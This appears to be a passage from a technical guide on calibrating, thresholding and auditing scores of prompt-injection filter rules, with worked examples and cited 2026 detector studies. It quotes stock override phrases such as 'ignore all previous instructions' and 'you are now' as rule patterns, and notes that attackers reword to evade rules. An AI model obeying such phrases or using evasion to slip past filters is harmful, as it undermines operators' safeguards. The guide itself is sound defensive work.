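| Brier score | 0.418 | 0.205 | 0.197 | 0.197 |

Fitting just two numbers gives nearly all of the improvement, although rule B's new score is still 11 points too high. Isotonic regression leaves the table of observed rates unchanged because the engineers had ranked the rules correctly.

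A filter with a dozen distinct scores should use the table, with one row per rule and a few imaginary hits added for rules that rarely fire. The curves give rules with the same old score the same new score, so they can't distinguish "ignore all previous instructions" from "you are now" if both start at 0.9. Isotonic regression is more useful for filters that add up weights and can produce many different totals.

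Platt scaling's one advantage over the table is that it also covers rules without any hits. The curve above maps a new score of 0.8 from the same engineers to 0.24. That is only a rough guess from four rules, but unlike an average of past precisions, it takes the engineers' ranking into account.

Adjusting scores with a rising curve can't make a filter better at telling attacks from harmless messages, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. Shire and Kim tried temperature scaling, which is Platt scaling with *b* fixed at zero, on their best detector. This cut the expected calibration error on ordinary test data from 1.1% to 0.5%. But with a threshold of 0.5, the detector flagged 38% of the harmless security-related prompts both before and after, because dividing log-odds by a positive number can't move a score across 0.5.

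### Testing the correction on new hits

The corrected scores will always look good on the hits used to set them, so the auditor should test them on later hits. Suppose rule B's new score of 0.28 comes from October's hits, and people then label 60 of its hits from November and find that 16 are real. On these hits, the Brier score is 0.54 for the old score of 0.85 and 0.20 for the new one. The 95% interval for November's precision is 17% to 39%, which includes 0.28 but not 0.85. Testing on a later month also shows whether the traffic has changed, which a random split of October's hits can't do.

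Thresholds also need to be tested on data that wasn't used to choose them. Alves and Vermeersch chose thresholds on 90% of their answers and tested them on the rest. For one scoring method, the threshold was meant to make 97% of the released answers correct, but only 94.2% were, so the error rate was nearly twice the target. Their best method met all its targets.

An operator who wants to guarantee a minimum precision needs many more labels. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many checked cases are needed for an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that precision is at least 90%. If the true precision is 95%, one group of rules needs 179 cases. Showing it for fifty groups at once takes 450 cases per group, or 13,407 per group if the true precision is 91%. A team with fifty rules should therefore promise a figure well below the precision it expects,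 or make the promise for groups of similar rules.

### A blocking threshold from costs

Once a score is a believable probability, the costs of the two possible mistakes determine when to block. Let *c* be the cost of blocking a harmless message and *m* the cost of letting an attack through. If a hit is real with probability *p*, blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*, and letting it through has an expected cost of *p* × *m*. Blocking is cheaper when

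*p* > *c* / (*c* + *m*)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this formula to the computer scientist Charles Elkan, though similar reasoning is older. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), the formula arose independently in general work on costs and losses and in medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer introduced it.

If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, and the filter can only block or let through, it should block when the probability of an attack is above 1/21, or about 0.05. A rule that is right 25% of the time should therefore block. In 100 hits, blocking causes 75 false alarms, or 75 units of harm, while letting everything through allows 25 attacks, or 500 units. A rule that is right 3% of the time should not block, because 97 false alarms do more harm than three misses, which add up to 60 units.

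The formula also shows what an existing threshold implies about costs:

| Threshold | Implied costs |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | A miss costs 2.3 times as much as a false alarm |
| 0.5 | They cost the same |
| 0.8 | A false alarm costs 4 times as much as a miss |
| 0.95 | A false alarm costs 19 times as much as a miss |

Blocking at 0.8 treats a wrongly blocked customer as four times as bad as a successful attack, which would probably surprise many operators who use that threshold. They may have chosen 0.8 because their scores were too high. If so, correcting the scores without lowering the threshold could disable most of the filter, so the two should change together.

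In some filters, a false alarm is worse than a miss. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) weighted false alarms from 1 to 50 times as heavily as misses. At weights above 30, the threshold that worked best on test data was 1, which made the filter useless for telling vandalism from good edits.

Nobody knows exactly how much harm a missed attack does, but a range is often enough. If a miss does between 5 and 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the precision threshold for blocking is between 2% and 17%. Rule B, whose precision is between 20% and 31%, should block throughout that range. For a rule with a precision of 10%, the decision depends on where in the range the threshold falls, so the operator has to estimate the harms more carefully. The estimate for a miss should allow for later defences. If the AI system ignores half of the attacks that reach it, a miss does half as much harm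 on average.

*Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) points out that this threshold depends only on the costs, not on the data. So when attacks become rarer, the auditor should lower the score and leave the threshold unchanged.

If several rules fire on the same messages, the auditor should apply the formula to the hits that no other rule would block. A rule with 25% precision overall can still be wrong nearly every time it fires alone, in which case it adds false alarms and stops almost no additional attacks.

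### Sending hits to a person

Human review is a third option, and its cost is mostly the reviewer's time and the delay. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 unit, a miss 20 and a review 0.2, and the reviewer is always right. The expected costs per hit are:

| Chance that the hit is real | Let through | Block | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.20 | Let through |
| 25% | 5.00 | 0.75 | 0.20 | Review |
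| 60% | 12.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Review |
| 95% | 19.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 | Block |

Review has the lowest expected loss when the probability lies between 0.2/20, or 1%, and 1 − 0.2/1, or 80%. So the 25% rule, which should block when there are no reviewers, should send its matches to a person when there are some.

If reviewers can't keep up, they should start with the hits closest to the blocking threshold of 5%, where review saves the most compared with the better automatic choice. Review saves about 0.75 units per hit at 5%, 0.55 at 25%, and only 0.20 at 60%. Many designs instead send reviewers the hits scored around 50%, which makes sense only if blocking a harmless request and allowing a harmful one are about equally bad.

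In a live chat, the cost of a delay may be so high that review is never worthwhile. A cheaper check may still help. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection*, the guide to a commercial filter, suggests a challenge for moderately suspicious prompts, which adds friction without blocking them. (Cloudflare's scores run from 1 to 99, with low numbers the most suspicious, and the guide doesn't present them as probabilities.)

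Reviewers' decisions can also serve as labels, but only for the hits that reach them. Alves and Vermeersch recommend that people also check some of the high-confidence answers, to notice changes and collect data for retraining. A filter team should do the same with hits that the filter blocks automatically. Cloudflare advises logging hits first, reviewing them, adjusting the threshold and only then switching to blocking. This is a good order, but a log that only covers scores up to 40 will miss attacks that scored 60. To find those, the team also needs to review a sample of unflagged messages.

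### How scores go stale

A correct score can become wrong in three ways. Attacks can become more or less common, harmless users can start writing differently, and attackers can stop using a phrase once they notice that it gets them blocked. Here is what each change does to the invented rule that catches 30% of attacks and fires on 0.1% of harmless messages, in a million messages:

| What changed | Real hits | False hits | All hits | Precision |
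|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one attack in 1,000 messages) | 300 | 999 | 1,299 | 23% |
| Attacks become four times as common | 1,200 | 996 | 2,196 | 55% |
| Customers start pasting in a security newsletter | 300 | 1,896 | 2,196 | 14% |
| Attackers reword, and recall falls to 5% | 50 | 999 | 1,049 | 5% |

The auditor can correct for the first kind of change without any new labels for the rule:

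new odds that a hit is real = old odds × (new odds of an attack / old odds of an attack)

For this rule, the old odds are 300:999. The odds that a message is an attack rise about fourfold, from 1:999 to 4:996, so the new odds are about 1.2:1, a probability of 55%. The same correction explains the fall in precision from 89% to 7% that Shire and Kim calculated for rarer attacks.

The correction works only if the rule's recall and false positive rate stay the same. The newsletter raises the false positive rate and the rewording lowers the recall, but the share of attacks stays at one in 1,000 in both cases. The formula would therefore still give a precision of 23%, and only new labels can show that the actual precision has fallen to 14% in one case and 5% in the other.

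The number of hits can't replace those labels. A wave of attacks and a newsletter each raise it to 2,196, but the attacks more than double the rule's precision, while the newsletter nearly halves it. A drop in hits could mean that attackers have given up or that they have found wording the rule misses. To find out which, someone has to look for attacks among the unflagged messages.

If the traffic changes slowly, the auditor can give old evidence less weight by halving all earlier counts every three months. Rule B's 58.5 out of 210 then becomes about 29 out of 105. If 20 of the next 100 hits are real, the new score is 49 out of 205, or 0.24.

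### Do thresholds carry over to new settings?

Several studies from 2026 set a detector's threshold on one kind of text and then used it on another. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors, most of which use a language model's internal signals. They set each threshold so that the detector would flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. One detector then flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the language model. On a second set of real prompts, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5%. Because they set the thresholds on only 200 prompts, the rates could differ from 5% by chance, but chance would rarely produce a rate above about 9%.

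Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought that detector's false positive rate back to between 3% and 5%, but it also missed many more attacks. With one language model, its average detection rate over twelve families of jailbreak fell from 97% to 57%. With another, it caught only 0.2% of one family, even though its AUROC for that family was 0.92. A small change in the threshold can greatly change the detection rate. In one case, a change that raised the false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% raised detection of a family from 11% to 100%.

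In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set thresholds for three released prompt-injection detectors so that each flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. At the same thresholds, the detectors flagged 46%, 19% and 13% of harmless prompts that contained typical attack words.

Rankings usually carry over to new data better than thresholds. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for backdoors, hidden triggers planted in a model. Its AUROC was between 0.87 and 1.0 on four kinds of task, but a threshold that suited one could be badly wrong for another. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained models to estimate the probability that a guardrail's decision was right, then tested them on unseen datasets. The estimates were off by at least 20 percentage points on average, and the best AUROC was 0.78. The researchers recommend choosing thresholds from test results and not taking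 the probabilities literally.

Fitting a correction in advance doesn't solve this. In the *UniGuard* experiments, temperature scaling still left an average expected calibration error of 18 points on three kinds of input that the guard had not been trained on.

A changed base rate can explain part of a drop in precision. With a fixed threshold, Alves and Vermeersch's best method had a precision of 95% on familiar datasets and 88% on six new ones. The language model also gave fewer correct answers on the new datasets (65% instead of 81%), and the odds correction for that change alone predicts a precision of 89%. But the method's recall also fell, from 76% to 63%, so the scores had changed too, and the close match may be partly luck.

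*CARE* (2026) found that thresholds mostly carried over between datasets. It describes a safety layer for medical summaries that limits how often important facts are left out. With a limit of 15%, the error rate stayed within the limit in 19 of 20 transfers between datasets and reached 15.5% in the other. The thresholds had a wide safety margin on the original data, which offset much of the change between datasets. However, they were no longer efficient after the transfer, and the study recommends recalibrating for a new domain.

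All of these systems use learned scores, so the results give little evidence of how far a hand-assigned score would drift. But they support setting the threshold on the operator's own traffic. An operator who can't do that yet should log hits instead of blocking them, or leave a wide margin.

### A maintenance routine

The following routine should suit a team with a few dozen rules. The exact numbers matter less than doing it regularly.

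1. **Every week, compare each rule's hits with its usual number.** Investigate if they have doubled or halved. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses the same limits for false positive rates when it judges whether a model update has damaged a guardrail. Rules with fewer than about ten hits a week need a longer period, because their counts often double by chance.
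2. **Every month, label 20 random hits from each rule that blocks.** Add them to the rule's counts and update its score.
3. **Every three months, label a sample of unflagged messages.** This shows whether attacks have become more common and whether attackers have found new wording.
4. **Before any change takes effect, run the old and new scores on the same saved messages.** List every decision that differs and have someone read a sample of them.
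5. **Repeat the full audit when something important changes.** This could be the pattern, the product, the definition of an attack or the cost of a mistake.

A monthly sample of 20 hits can catch only large changes. If rule B's precision is still 28%, about 6 of the 20 should be real, and the chance of finding fewer than 2 or more than 10 is only 2%, so those limits cause few false alarms. But if the precision has halved to 14%, a single sample has only about a one-in-five chance of falling outside them. So the auditor should also look at the 60 hits from the last three months together.

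### The audit record

Each rule needs a one-page record that lets someone else repeat the audit. This invented example is for rule B at the airline help desk:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "28% of this rule's hits in customer messages are attacks." |
| Rule | Rule B, version 7, with the exact pattern |
| Previous score | 0.85, an engineer's judgement, counted as 10 hits |
| Data | 200 hits from the live log, labelled by two people who could not see the score, using version 3 of the definition of an attack |
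| Dates | Hits from 1–31 October 2026, labelled by 9 November |
| Precision | 50 of 200, or 25% (95% interval 20–31%) |
| Brier parts, whole filter, old scores | Reliability error 0.221 (0.138 from this rule), resolution 0.043, uncertainty 0.240 |
| Test on new hits | 60 hits from November, 16 real; Brier score 0.20 with the new score, 0.54 with the old |
| Base rate | About one attack in 1,000 messages |
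| Costs | False alarm 1, miss 20, review 0.2 |
| Action | Send to review; block if no reviewer is free within five minutes |
| Owner | A named engineer, and a named deputy |
| New audit if | Weekly hits double or halve; fewer than 2 or more than 10 of the monthly 20 are real; the pattern, product or definition changes; or six months pass |

The record should include the base rate, because nobody can apply the odds correction later without it. It should also include the previous score and the name of the engineer who assigned it, so that after ten or twenty such records the team can calculate how many imaginary hits that engineer's next score should count as.
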